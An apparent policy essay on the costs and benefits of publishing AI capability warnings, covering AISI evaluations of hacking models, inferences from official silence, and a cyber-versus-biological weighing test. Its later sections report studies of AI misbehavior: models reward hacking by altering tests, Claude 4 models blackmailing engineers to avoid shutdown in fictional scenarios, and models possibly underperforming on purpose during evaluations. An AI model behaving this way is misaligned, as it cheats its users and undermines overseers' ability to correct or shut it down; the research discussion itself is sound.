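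The security company Aisle reportedly reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. This makes Mythos look less special, but it also means that restricting Mythos kept less out of misusers' hands than it seemed to.

Other people thought the danger was mostly a sales pitch. Sam Altman, who complained of "fear-based marketing", is a rival, but several readers of the essay made the same charge in comments. One compared the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and dismissed its claims as "pure marketing hype". The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising a quality that customers pay for.

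AISI's evaluation settled some of this. Mythos Preview did something in AISI's tests that no earlier model had done, so the claims weren't pure hype. But it also failed in seven of its ten attempts on a network with nobody defending it, which falls far short of showing that no company was safe. AISI published the failures along with the successes, something Schneier and Lie had found missing from Anthropic's account. The evaluation didn't answer their question about false alarms, because a capture-the-flag test records whether the model got the flag, not how many nonexistent flaws it reported along the way.

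Without independent tests, even official agencies have to rely on the developer. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* attributes one of Mythos's abilities to Anthropic ("Anthropic says"), then states as fact that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws. Officials can also overstate what models can do on their own initiative. According to CMS's summary, the British financial authorities' statement in May said that current models already exceed a skilled human practitioner, and work faster and at lower cost. AISI's April results did not support such a broad claim, and readers could notice the difference only because AISI had published those results.

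Private reporting can't provide this benefit. If AISI had sent its results only to Anthropic, the company would have learned how its model performed, but a skeptical board would still have had to rely on the company's own claims. The board might then believe the hype and waste money on the wrong protection, or dismiss everything as hype and do nothing.

Independent confirmation also has a drawback. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the company's own label for a dangerous level of skill, and AISI said its results supported the rating. Boards now have more reason to take the rating seriously, but so do misusers and customers who want the most capable model, so even an entirely honest test can be good publicity for the developer.

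Schneier and Lie also objected that a private company was deciding by itself which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, while people who depended on the rest had no say. They asked for independent audits and for developers to publish overall performance figures. Voters need some of the same information to judge whether a government was right to restrict a model or leave it alone. Publishing it benefits the public in this way even if no organization installs an update as a result.

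### Moonshot's change to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Published warnings may also lead developers to build less dangerous models. Three months after AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot announced that it had deliberately reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability but didn't reverse it.

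Nothing on record connects Moonshot's decision to the July assessment, in which officials had reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot said it did not want to advance the frontier of hacking ability with open weights, and the AsiaOne article doesn't mention the assessment. Another possible explanation is that, a week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. A Beijing company has more reason to worry about those controls than about a British and American test report.

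The assessment may still have played some part, since a developer that wants to stay behind the frontier has to know where it is, and published tests are one way to find out. Proving this would require evidence from inside Moonshot, such as a message citing the assessment or a record that work on filtering the training data began soon after July 23.

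## Competitors, rival states and what silence reveals

Rival developers and foreign governments also read capability warnings. They can build a similar model, train one on the original's answers, or steal the weights, and a warning may convince them that doing so is worth the effort.

### What a rival learns from a score

Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to replicate it. A team that knows a solution exists can keep going after failures that would otherwise have made it give up. Bostrom adds that a general idea may be enough guidance for a well-prepared developer, who can work out the details.

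Suppose a company could spend $200 million on giving its next model a new skill, and would earn $1 billion if it succeeded. The investment makes sense only if the chance of success is above 20%. The company puts the chance at 10%, so it doesn't invest. Then a competitor announces a model with that skill, and the company raises its estimate to 60% and invests. If an official test later raises the estimate to 65%, the company does nothing differently, because it has already decided to invest.

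The official test matters more when people distrust the announcement. If the company's managers had suspected hype and raised their estimate only to 18%, independent confirmation could have raised it past 20%. AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview could have had this effect on a skeptical board at another company, though nobody has shown that it did.

A score also gives very little information about how to build the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Mythos's dangerous skills came from the same general improvements that every other leading developer was pursuing, without any specialized training in hacking. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, may be passing on the company's view. If the report is right, rivals had no special trick to copy and were heading toward the same skills whether or not anyone issued a warning.

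### How quickly rivals matched Mythos

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI was already finalizing a similar model that it planned to offer only to a small set of companies, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Developers usually need months to produce such a model, so OpenAI can't have started because of the announcement or the accidental leak about Mythos two weeks earlier. AISI had not yet published anything about Mythos.

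Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, told Axios that other companies would release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months. Some rivals were faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that same April, was a large advance in hacking ability, though it still trailed Mythos Preview. By late July, according to The Decoder, four publicly available closed models and Kimi K3 had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company.

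These dates show how fast rivals caught up, but not why. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about three months after AISI's report on Mythos Preview, so the report could in principle have influenced the last part of Kimi K3's development. But rivals looking for encouragement could already find it in Anthropic's own figures, which were available from the first day. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could reproduce a known flaw and build a working demonstration attack on the first try in 83.1% of cases.

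Moonshot may also have copied more directly. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused it of distillation, meaning training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable model. Distillation requires many of the other model's answers, and a government score would only help a developer choose which model to copy.

The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot would have found few hacking answers to train on. This is speculation, and Kimi K3 might be worse at hacking for other reasons. But if the explanation is correct, safeguards on a closed model slow down imitators as well as criminals.

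Governments can also steal a model. Platformer observes that the incentive to steal Anthropic's weights rose significantly with Mythos. Official confirmation of the model's capabilities could raise it further, since even a large intelligence service has to choose its targets. However, a service able to steal the weights of a leading American model would probably have been watching Anthropic for years already.

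### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes the best-developed argument that publicity is worth the risk of encouraging competitors. He wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* in 2023 at the request of ARC Evals, a testing group that he had helped to start and that is now called METR. The following year he became head of AI safety at the institute that later became CAISI. The essay is mostly about agents, which are programs that let a language model work toward a goal step by step. Its argument has five premises:

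1. Better public understanding of what models can do reduces risk. Developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and governments respond mainly to evidence of danger.
2. The same information speeds up AI development, because people who had underestimated the models invest more and researchers learn what to improve.
3. This speedup is small. The people pushing hardest already know what models can do, and progress also depends on chips, money and trained staff.
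4. Part of the speedup is temporary, since early investment uses up easy improvements that developers would otherwise have made later.
5. Better agents may be a relatively safe form of progress, because people can follow the steps an agent takes more easily than the workings of one larger model.

Christiano guesses that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent". He also makes what he calls a wild guess that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster development. That ratio doesn't depend on the premise that agents are safer.

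The premise about temporary speedup is easiest to follow with his numbers. Christiano estimates that speeding up AI by one day through better agents gives back half a day later, and he finds anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He thinks a day later on is worth at least twice as much as a day now, because researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying more attention. Measured in present days:

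Net effect = (days returned later × value of each later day) − 1

If half a day comes back and returned time counts double, the speedup causes no net gain or loss. If 0.9 days come back, the net gain is 0.8 days. If no time comes back, the whole day is lost.

### Replies to Christiano

ARC Evals reported some evidence against its own side in *Managing risks of our own work* (2023). The organization wrote that Toran Bruce Richards, who created an early agent program called Auto-GPT, said he was inspired by a description of ARC Evals' tests of whether agents could become dangerous. OpenAI had published that description in a safety document about its GPT-4 model.

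ARC Evals thinks somebody would have built a program like Auto-GPT soon anyway, because the developers of LangChain, another tool for building agents, had started independently before the tests became public. Christiano similarly says that several people independently discovered chain of thought, the technique of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, within two months of GPT-3's release. He also says that Auto-GPT became popular before it worked. The published tests inspired a developer, but they probably did little to speed up the field.

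Even so, the group accepted in *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, a statement on how it supervises its own work, that publishing its full methods could make harmful capabilities easier to develop. On average, its staff were sympathetic to Christiano's arguments but less confident in them than he was.

Another objection to the premise that understanding reduces risk is that scores don't make anyone act. Legislators can ignore a test result, and the American government responded to the events of 2026 partly by publishing less. Many of the people Christiano most wants to inform, such as developers and senior officials, could also learn the results privately. The benefit of publishing the results is therefore smaller than the benefit of sharing them at all, which is what his ratio measures. He does give one reason for wide publicity that doesn't apply to private briefings, which is that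 reckless policies are harder to defend when everyone knows what the models can do.

Developers may also compete for high scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, because a high place in a published ranking attracts customers who want a capable model for legitimate work. Z.ai, for example, advertised GLM-5.3's hacking scores.

The premise that the speedup is small looks stronger in 2026 than it did in 2023, because the leading companies are already spending enormous sums and are unlikely to spend more because of one more score. But the premise that lost time is recovered later looks weaker. Christiano was accepting a loss of time in 2023 in exchange for more valuable time later, when AI systems would be dangerous and governments alert. If that period has now begun, a day lost today is one of the valuable days. The half day recovered later is then worth no more than the time lost, so the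 formula gives a net loss of half a day.

The essay is also mainly about the risk of AI systems taking control from people. Its estimate of the downsides includes faster development but leaves out criminals who use the results to pick a model, so the ratio of five to ten, even if correct, applies only to competitors.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used to believe that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he says he now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will use spying and hacking to find out what American companies have. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. (AGI here means a system at least as good as the best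 people at every kind of mental work.)

The comparison works for a government with a large intelligence service, but less well for a small company or an open-weight developer, which can't spy on Anthropic the way the Soviet Union spied on the United States. If secrecy holds anyone back, it is probably these weaker rivals, some of which publish model weights that nobody can take back.

### Inferring bad news from silence

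Officials who say nothing may still reveal something. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that when a seller could prove a product's quality but doesn't, buyers should expect the worst, because a seller with good news would have shared it.

The same logic can apply to a testing body. Suppose the body rates models from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very dangerous), each rating is equally common, and it wants to keep the public calm. At first it publishes only the 1s and 2s. Readers who see no rating for a model then guess the average of 3, 4 and 5, which is 4. A model rated 3 now looks worse than it is, so the body has a reason to publish the 3s too. Readers then raise their guess for the remaining models to 4.5, which gives the body a reason to publish the 4s. After that, readers can tell that any model without a published rating is a 5.

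This complete unraveling happens only if readers know that the body has tested the model, wants to reassure them and is free to publish. Officials may instead be silent because they are short of staff, the developer refused access, or the results are classified, so their silence is some evidence of a dangerous capability but not proof.

For example, suppose that 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a testing body publishes its results for 90% of the harmless models but only 10% of the dangerous ones. It will stay silent about eight harmless models and 18 dangerous ones. A reader who initially gave each model a 20% chance of being dangerous should now give an unreported one a 69% chance (18 in 26). If the body instead withheld half of all its results at random, the chance would stay at 20%.

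Silence suggests the opposite when it comes from a body that mainly publishes alarming results. AISI's best-known reports of 2026 were about models that had done something new and worrying. If it publishes nothing about a model, most likely either the model is unremarkable or AISI never tested it.

The American halt reveals little about any particular model because CAISI has stopped publishing on all of them. People could have wondered when it began what officials had just seen, but the reported reason, a new executive order, was fairly mundane.

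Bostrom points out that concealment can also backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable and pursue it harder. His example of the allure of secrets is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

The physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred a military secret from an absence of publications. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, he joined the military but kept trying to follow uranium research. An encyclopedia entry, *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, describes how he noticed that foreign articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war, had disappeared. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy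 Flyorov* (2026), he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years.

Flyorov concluded that the work had become secret because other countries were trying to build a bomb. In 1942 he wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former superior, enclosing calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. When Kurchatov didn't reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin. He warned that once the West had a bomb there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the Soviet work.

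Flyorov's reasoning is better documented than the effect of his letter, on which historians' accounts differ. Linda Hall Library says Stalin promptly set up a bomb program in response. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Soviet spies were also reporting on the Western work at the time, so the Soviet Union might well have started its program without Flyorov.

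The silence was easy to notice because American scientific bodies had announced it. TIME reported that they had introduced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that *The Physical Review*, a leading physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that wasn't secret. This should have made Flyorov a little less sure of his conclusion, since a general clampdown would also have removed papers that had nothing to do with bombs.

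Flyorov was also only partly right. He believed that both the Germans and the Western Allies were working on a fission bomb. In 1945 he joined a Soviet mission to study the German project, and the Soviet scientists soon found that it had not advanced very far. He could tell from the missing papers that secret work probably existed, but not how well it was going. An accurate report on the German project would have worried him less than the silence did.

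Flyorov could interpret the silence because he was an expert and knew how often such papers normally appeared, and his government could act on his conclusion. Few criminals are in that position, but rival developers and intelligence services are. If AISI reported on biological risks for ten models in a row and omitted those risks for the eleventh, those readers would probably notice.

### Rules that make silence uninformative

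A testing body can prevent such inferences if it decides what to publish before it sees the results. It might commit to publishing a report on every leading model 30 days after release, using the same headings each time. If biological results are too sensitive to print, it would leave the biology section blank for every model, including the harmless ones.

| Publication rule | What readers can infer from silence | Main cost |
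|---|---|---|
| Publish mostly reassuring results | The result was probably bad | Silence becomes a vague warning |
| Publish only warnings | The model is unremarkable or untested | Each report singles out a model |
| Publish once a model passes a set score | No tested model has passed it | Rivals learn when one does |
| Publish on every model, on a fixed date and in a fixed format | Nothing, if the body never makes an exception | Testing is expensive and the timing inflexible |
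| Publish nothing | Nothing about any one model | Nobody gets a public warning |

The rule based on a set score resembles a proposal by Kokotajlo. He suggests that companies promise to post their best internal results on a public leaderboard once their models reach a stated level on certain tests, so that the public can take silence to mean that no participating company has reached that level. This works only if outsiders can catch a company that breaks the promise.

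Publishing on a fixed date in a fixed format hides the most, but it takes a lot of work. A cyber range can take months to build, and AISI and CAISI would have to test unremarkable models as carefully as alarming ones. They also depend on developers for early access, so if a developer refused, they would have to print "not tested" and let readers guess why.

When a testing body leaves results blank to hide the dangerous ones, defenders also don't see the reassuring ones. Suppose it tests 50 models a year and two have alarming biological results. To conceal which two, it has to withhold the reassuring results for the other 48.

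A fixed date can also fall at a bad moment, such as a week before a developer finishes fixing a safeguard. If the body postpones that one report, readers learn to treat every later delay as a sign of trouble, even one caused by a tester's illness. Adding a heading for a new danger causes a similar problem, because a heading that first appears in the report on a particular model suggests that the testers found something there. The body could add headings only once a year, but then it might know of a danger for months before it could report it under its rules.

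### Publication without officials

Officials can keep quiet themselves, but they can't stop other people from publishing. The public first heard of Mythos from the leak, and news of OpenAI's similar model came from the unnamed source who spoke to Axios. University researchers can keep ranking models, and American officials don't control the British testers, who kept publishing after CAISI stopped.

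Graham told Axios that Anthropic needed to talk publicly about Mythos so that the security industry would understand that such capabilities might be coming soon. If AISI had kept its evaluation secret, a competitor deciding whether to build a similar model would still have had Anthropic's impressive figures, but not the failures that AISI recorded.

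## Why the balance differs for cyber, biological and autonomy warnings

Premise 4 of the argument for silence is that a warning causes more harm than it prevents. Nobody has the data to check this for a real warning, but a short calculation shows which facts matter most. The result can easily favor publishing a warning about hacking and withholding one about biological weapons.

### Weighing added attacks against prevented ones

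The test compares two quantities over the same period, such as a year:

Added attacks = people newly made aware × share who attempt an attack × share who succeed

Prevented attacks = attacks expected anyway × share stopped by defenses that the warning prompts

If every attack does equal harm, officials should publish a warning when it prevents more attacks than it causes. All the numbers in this table are invented.

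| | Cyber warning | Biological warning |
|---|---|---|
| People newly made aware | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share who attempt an attack | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who succeed | 30% | 0.1% |
| Added attacks | 6 | 0.001 |
| Attacks expected anyway | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Share stopped by prompted defenses | 5% | 0.5% |
| Prevented attacks | 50 | 0.00005 |
| Share at which publishing breaks even | 0.6% | 10% |

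In the cyber example, 20 of the 200 people attempt an attack and six succeed, while better defenses stop 50 of the 1,000 attacks that would have happened anyway, so publishing prevents a net 44 attacks. In the biological example, only one person in the thousand makes an attempt, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. But the chance of an attack without the warning is only about 1%, so the new defenses have little to prevent, and the warning adds 20 times as many expected attacks as it stops.

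The break-even share is the number of attacks a warning adds divided by the number expected anyway. Publishing reduces attacks overall only if the defenses stop more than this share of the usual attacks, which is 0.6% for the cyber warning and 10% for the biological warning. The cyber share is lower because hacking is so common that six more successful attacks hardly change the total, while biological attacks are so rare that a single new attempt changes it noticeably.

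Both results depend heavily on how many people learn of the danger from the warning. If the cyber warning is news to 2,000 people instead of 200, it adds 60 attacks and staying silent is better. If the biological warning is news to only 40 people, it adds 0.00004 attacks and publishing is better. The lower biological figure is plausible because newspapers have been reporting for years that AI might help people make biological weapons.

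### What the test leaves out

Attacks differ in how much harm they do. A novice who acts on a cyber warning might only deface a school's website, while the defenses it prompts might stop a gang from shutting down a hospital. But the added attacks could also be the more harmful ones, since basic precautions mostly stop the clumsiest attackers. If each of the six added attacks did ten times as much damage as each of the 50 prevented ones, the cyber warning would add 60 units of harm and prevent 50.

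The harm from an attack also differs between fields. If a biological attack did a million times as much harm as a typical cyberattack, the net increase of 0.00095 biological attacks would be as bad as 950 cyberattacks. Publishing the biological warning would then be a far worse mistake than withholding the cyber one, even though it would almost certainly cause no attack.

Some defenses reduce the harm from an attack without preventing it. If doctors detect an outbreak a week earlier, the attacker has still succeeded, but fewer people die. Suppose the biological warning stopped no attacks but led to improvements that cut the harm from each attack by 10%. Expected harm would fall from 0.01 to 0.0099 (0.011 × 0.9), so publishing would be slightly better than not publishing.

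A warning can also deter people. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that the company monitors biological requests and may report egregious misuse to the police. Some misusers might give up after reading that, though others would choose an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

The test compares publicizing a warning with reporting it privately, so publicity counts as preventing the smallest share of attacks when officials could have phoned everyone who needed to act. The test also leaves out benefits other than prevented attacks, such as the public's ability to check a developer's claims.

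The share who succeed is particularly hard to measure. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a model's uplift as the ratio of people's performance with the model to their performance with ordinary tools alone. Its review found few such studies, and those had samples that were too small, lacked control groups or used methods that couldn't be compared across studies.

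The weighing test requires more than an accurate uplift ratio, because a fivefold uplift could mean that success rises from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%. It also depends on what people would have done without the warning. If the 20 would-be hackers in the cyber example would have attacked anyway with older tools, and four would have succeeded, the warning adds two successful attacks instead of six.

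The share can also rise after the warning comes out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a successful test shows only the minimum a model can do. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type in one set of tests, but 71% on the first attempt when other researchers gave it better supporting software. A warning that was nearly useless to misusers at publication could therefore become useful months later, even if no one released a new model.

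### Why biological defenses are slower

There are many cyber defenders, and most can act on a warning immediately. A company can disconnect an old server the same day it reads a warning, without asking anyone outside. The studies of software flaws suggest that a faster defense can make up for attacks starting earlier.

A company that reads a biological warning can do much less, because it can't develop a vaccine or inspect the orders placed with a DNA manufacturer. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan for using AI against biological threats, says that progress depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing, hospitals and public-health agencies. The partners OpenAI hopes to work with include national laboratories, research funders and universities. It offers its biology model to such institutions, so it has an interest in presenting them as the ones that matter.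 But OpenAI is probably right that a limited number of bodies would do most of the work, and officials could brief most of them privately.

Publicity might still lead voters to press for more spending on disease detection, and hospitals that no official would think to call could review their outbreak plans. These benefits would come slowly, but a misuser could read the same warning and start using a model that evening.

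*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that the danger of publishing information depends on who might misuse it. If the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, they probably know it already or will soon discover it, so publication mainly helps defenders. Publicizing even easily discovered information can be risky when the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have discovered it themselves.

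Biological weapons have traditionally been closer to the first situation, as al-Qaeda's trouble with its microbiologist suggests. A model that supplies some of the missing expertise makes less skilled people potential misusers too. Lewis and colleagues note that information is especially hazardous when it can substitute for another resource that misusers lack, which fairly describes what a capable model offers a novice. Pointing to such a model therefore becomes riskier as the model improves, even if anyone who looked could find it.

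Secrecy isn't automatically safer. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, but this also limited how many groups could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories obtained the organism and tested it, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. Outsiders likewise can't find errors in an AI evaluation that is kept secret.

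The bird flu dispute of 2011 was harder. Two laboratories had altered the H5N1 virus in ways that suggested it could become transmissible between people, and a US advisory board recommended that they not publish. Publication might have helped someone build a weapon, but secrecy would have deprived health officials of a list of mutations to watch for in wild birds. Lewis and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of nature as one of the adversaries. A warning about an AI model's biological skills offers no comparable benefit, because knowing that a model can troubleshoot a virology experiment doesn't help anyone track bird flu.

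The remaining case began in 2001, when Australian researchers published a paper on an engineered mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Others feared that someone could do the same to smallpox, mousepox's far deadlier relative. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and encouraged work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues think that reasons for publishing, such as raising the alarm, should meet a higher standard when the worst outcome threatens civilization. In the weighing test, the added attacks deserve much greater weight if one of them could be that bad.

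If officials are going to keep a finding secret, they should decide to do so early, because a public dispute over whether to release it advertises it and lets misusers learn which methods experts fear most.

### How developers worded biological warnings

AISI's best-known reports of 2026 are about hacking, so the wording of biological warnings is easier to study in Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements. Companies issued these, so they aren't capability warnings in the strict sense, but the companies faced the same choice about how much to reveal.

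In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. It requires them for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* stated that the company had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic described the decision as a precaution, and its testing team later explained that the company could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 could give such help.

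Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 could help a misuser, which is a weaker claim than saying it could and gives a misuser less reason to try the model. Anthropic offered little evidence that misusers could use beyond general statements, such as that Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor at some related tasks. It also described in some detail how Opus 4 was better guarded than before. Filters checked requests and answers as they came in, and Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around them.

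On June 18, 2025, OpenAI said more directly that it expected its upcoming models to reach "High" capability in biology, meaning they could meaningfully help novices with basic training create biological or chemical threats. It added that getting into laboratories and obtaining sensitive materials remained difficult, and that its assessments relied on assumptions that were hard to test. It published this warning before releasing any such model, and said it would withhold details that could help people get around its safeguards.

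OpenAI also named defenses for others to work on, including screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting new pathogens early. It planned a July summit on the subject with invited government researchers and nonprofit groups. That month it also released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having High capability in biology, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Anyone who began preparing on June 18 therefore had at most six weeks before the release. A software team can do a lot in six weeks, but that is very little time to build a system for detecting pathogens.

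Journalists don't always preserve a warning's careful wording. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) contained none of the qualifications, and the article described a future in which amateurs could move from crude homemade weapons to sophisticated ones. This is close to the message that caught al-Zawahiri's attention in the 1990s. Officials don't control headlines, though they can choose words that journalists are less likely to exaggerate.

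A year later, OpenAI's wording was still general. In its June 2026 plan, OpenAI promises to publish high-level findings when doing so creates no information hazards. AISI's cyber reports, by contrast, give success rates, step counts and prices. The vaguer biological statements are less useful to misusers, but a skeptical reader cannot check whether a model deserves the "High" label. This is a reasonable tradeoff if few readers could act on the details, but it makes confidential independent testing more important.

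### Autonomy findings

Officials may also report that a model can work for long periods without human direction, deceive the people overseeing it, or avoid being shut down. Such a finding is of little use to an ordinary misuser. A criminal who learns that a model sometimes hides its intentions from its developer learns mainly that it may not reliably help with a crime. In the weighing test, the share of readers who attempt an attack because of the finding is close to zero, so even a small benefit would justify publishing.

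The exception is the ability to finish long tasks alone, which is useful to anyone with a long task, including misusers. When GPT-6 Astra completed AISI's hardest cyber range, it showed autonomy as well as hacking skill. Officials deciding whether to publicize a result like that should treat it as a cyber warning.

Competitors have more reason to be interested, as when ARC Evals' tests inspired Auto-GPT. The harm in that case comes from faster development, which the weighing test doesn't count.

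The people who can respond to an autonomy finding are mostly developers and governments. Officials could tell the developer privately, but legislators and voters need public evidence to decide what companies may build. Barnett and Thiergart see this as a good use of evaluations, which can give people in a policy dispute a common set of facts.

They also argue that autonomy is harder to test than misuse. To assess misuse, testers have to be better than attackers at getting harmful work out of a model. But a model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester discovered, or do badly on purpose during the tests. A reassuring autonomy result therefore proves much less than an alarming one. Officials who publish a reassuring result should explain this limitation, or readers may relax without good reason.

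### Reports that later models learn from

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including text about AI, so a report describing how models deceive their overseers could end up in a later model's training data. If models learn from such text how an AI is expected to behave, warnings about bad behavior might make that behavior more likely.

Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in 2025 (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the user wanted, for example by altering the test that grades the model's code. The team generated one set of documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking and another that described it as never reward hacking. Both sets discussed the behavior without demonstrating it.

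After the largest model was trained on the documents that described Claude as a reward hacker, its rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. The rate for Haiku, a smaller model, rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Documents that said the opposite lowered the rates to 3.5% and 2.9%. One of the other models showed no increase, and the team couldn't explain why. Later, more realistic training to make the models helpful and harmless almost entirely removed the worst effects, such as deception and tampering with tests, but some smaller effects remained.

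The experiment used far more text than any government publishes. The harmful set contained about 150 million tokens, and most of the change came within the first 59 million, or roughly 44 million words. An official body would have to write about 4,400 reports of 10,000 words each to match that. Journalists and bloggers would repeat its findings many times, but in ordinary training all of this would be mixed into a far larger body of text.

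Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to ordinary conditions by training small models almost from scratch. For some of the models, invented documents about AI systems behaving badly or well made up about 1% of the training text. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers and users would want. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

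| Training text | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about bad behavior had a modest effect that didn't extend to scenarios outside the documents. After further training, that model was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, although bad examples added late in the initial training had a lasting effect. Documents about good behavior had a much larger effect, and most of the improvement remained after further training.

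Removing discussion of AI from the training data reduced misaligned choices in both sets of scenarios, which is more troubling for people who publish warnings. But the filter removed science fiction about evil robots along with technical reports, so the experiment can't show how much the reports contributed. The models were also far smaller than leading ones, and choosing between two written options is a crude measure of how a model would act.

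In *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) also suspect that science fiction is the main reason Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models relied on expectations about AI absorbed earlier. Misbehavior was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind lasted through later training.

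Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a statement in which the company said it believed that internet text portraying AI as evil was the original source of the behavior. The experiments are better evidence that good stories help than that bad ones caused the behavior, because good stories could improve a model whether or not bad ones had harmed it. The benefit also has limits. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to protect a model with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, but reward hacking still led to wider misalignment.

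Published research has changed a commercial model in one well-documented case. In the technical report released with Claude 4, Anthropic described an early version of Opus 4 that sometimes behaved as if it were in the fictional setting of an experiment, referring to instructions from an invented chicken company called Jones Foods. Anthropic had published about 150,000 transcripts from that experiment, and they had ended up in the training data without the text explaining that the setting was fictional. Extra training removed most of the problem, and Anthropic thought the transcripts were very unlikely to have affected the model's behavior more broadly. But Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment, because the model had effectively been trained on them.

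This case involved an enormous number of raw transcripts, and a typical capability warning contains none. Most warnings also describe what a model can do when asked, whereas the documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment described what a model tends to do. The concern therefore applies mainly to autonomy reports about deception or resistance to shutdown, especially if officials publish the test scenarios and the model's responses. Anthropic now adds canary strings to the transcripts it publishes. These are distinctive pieces of text that let developers find such material and leave it out of training. An official body could do the same with almost no effort, though the strings protect only the models of developers who look for them.

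## Publishing the finding without the details

Most testing bodies practice partial disclosure. Whether this reduces risk while keeping most of a warning's benefit depends on what they leave out. Omitting a model's name mainly affects people choosing a model, whereas withholding a test question mainly makes it harder for developers to train for the test.

### AISI's methods and its unnamed models

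AISI chose partial disclosure early. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024), it said it kept the details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". It planned to publish only some of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

The worry about manipulation probably concerns developers more than misusers. A company that knew the test questions could train its model on them, and the score would then be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Keeping the questions secret helps keep the score reliable, which defenders need if they are going to act on it. Misusers lose very little from this secrecy, because the questions are not much help in an attack.

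In the same document, AISI reported a danger without identifying any model. Its researchers tested a set of language models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A government minister could learn from this how quickly models were improving at biology, but a misuser would learn only that newer models were better, which was already well known.

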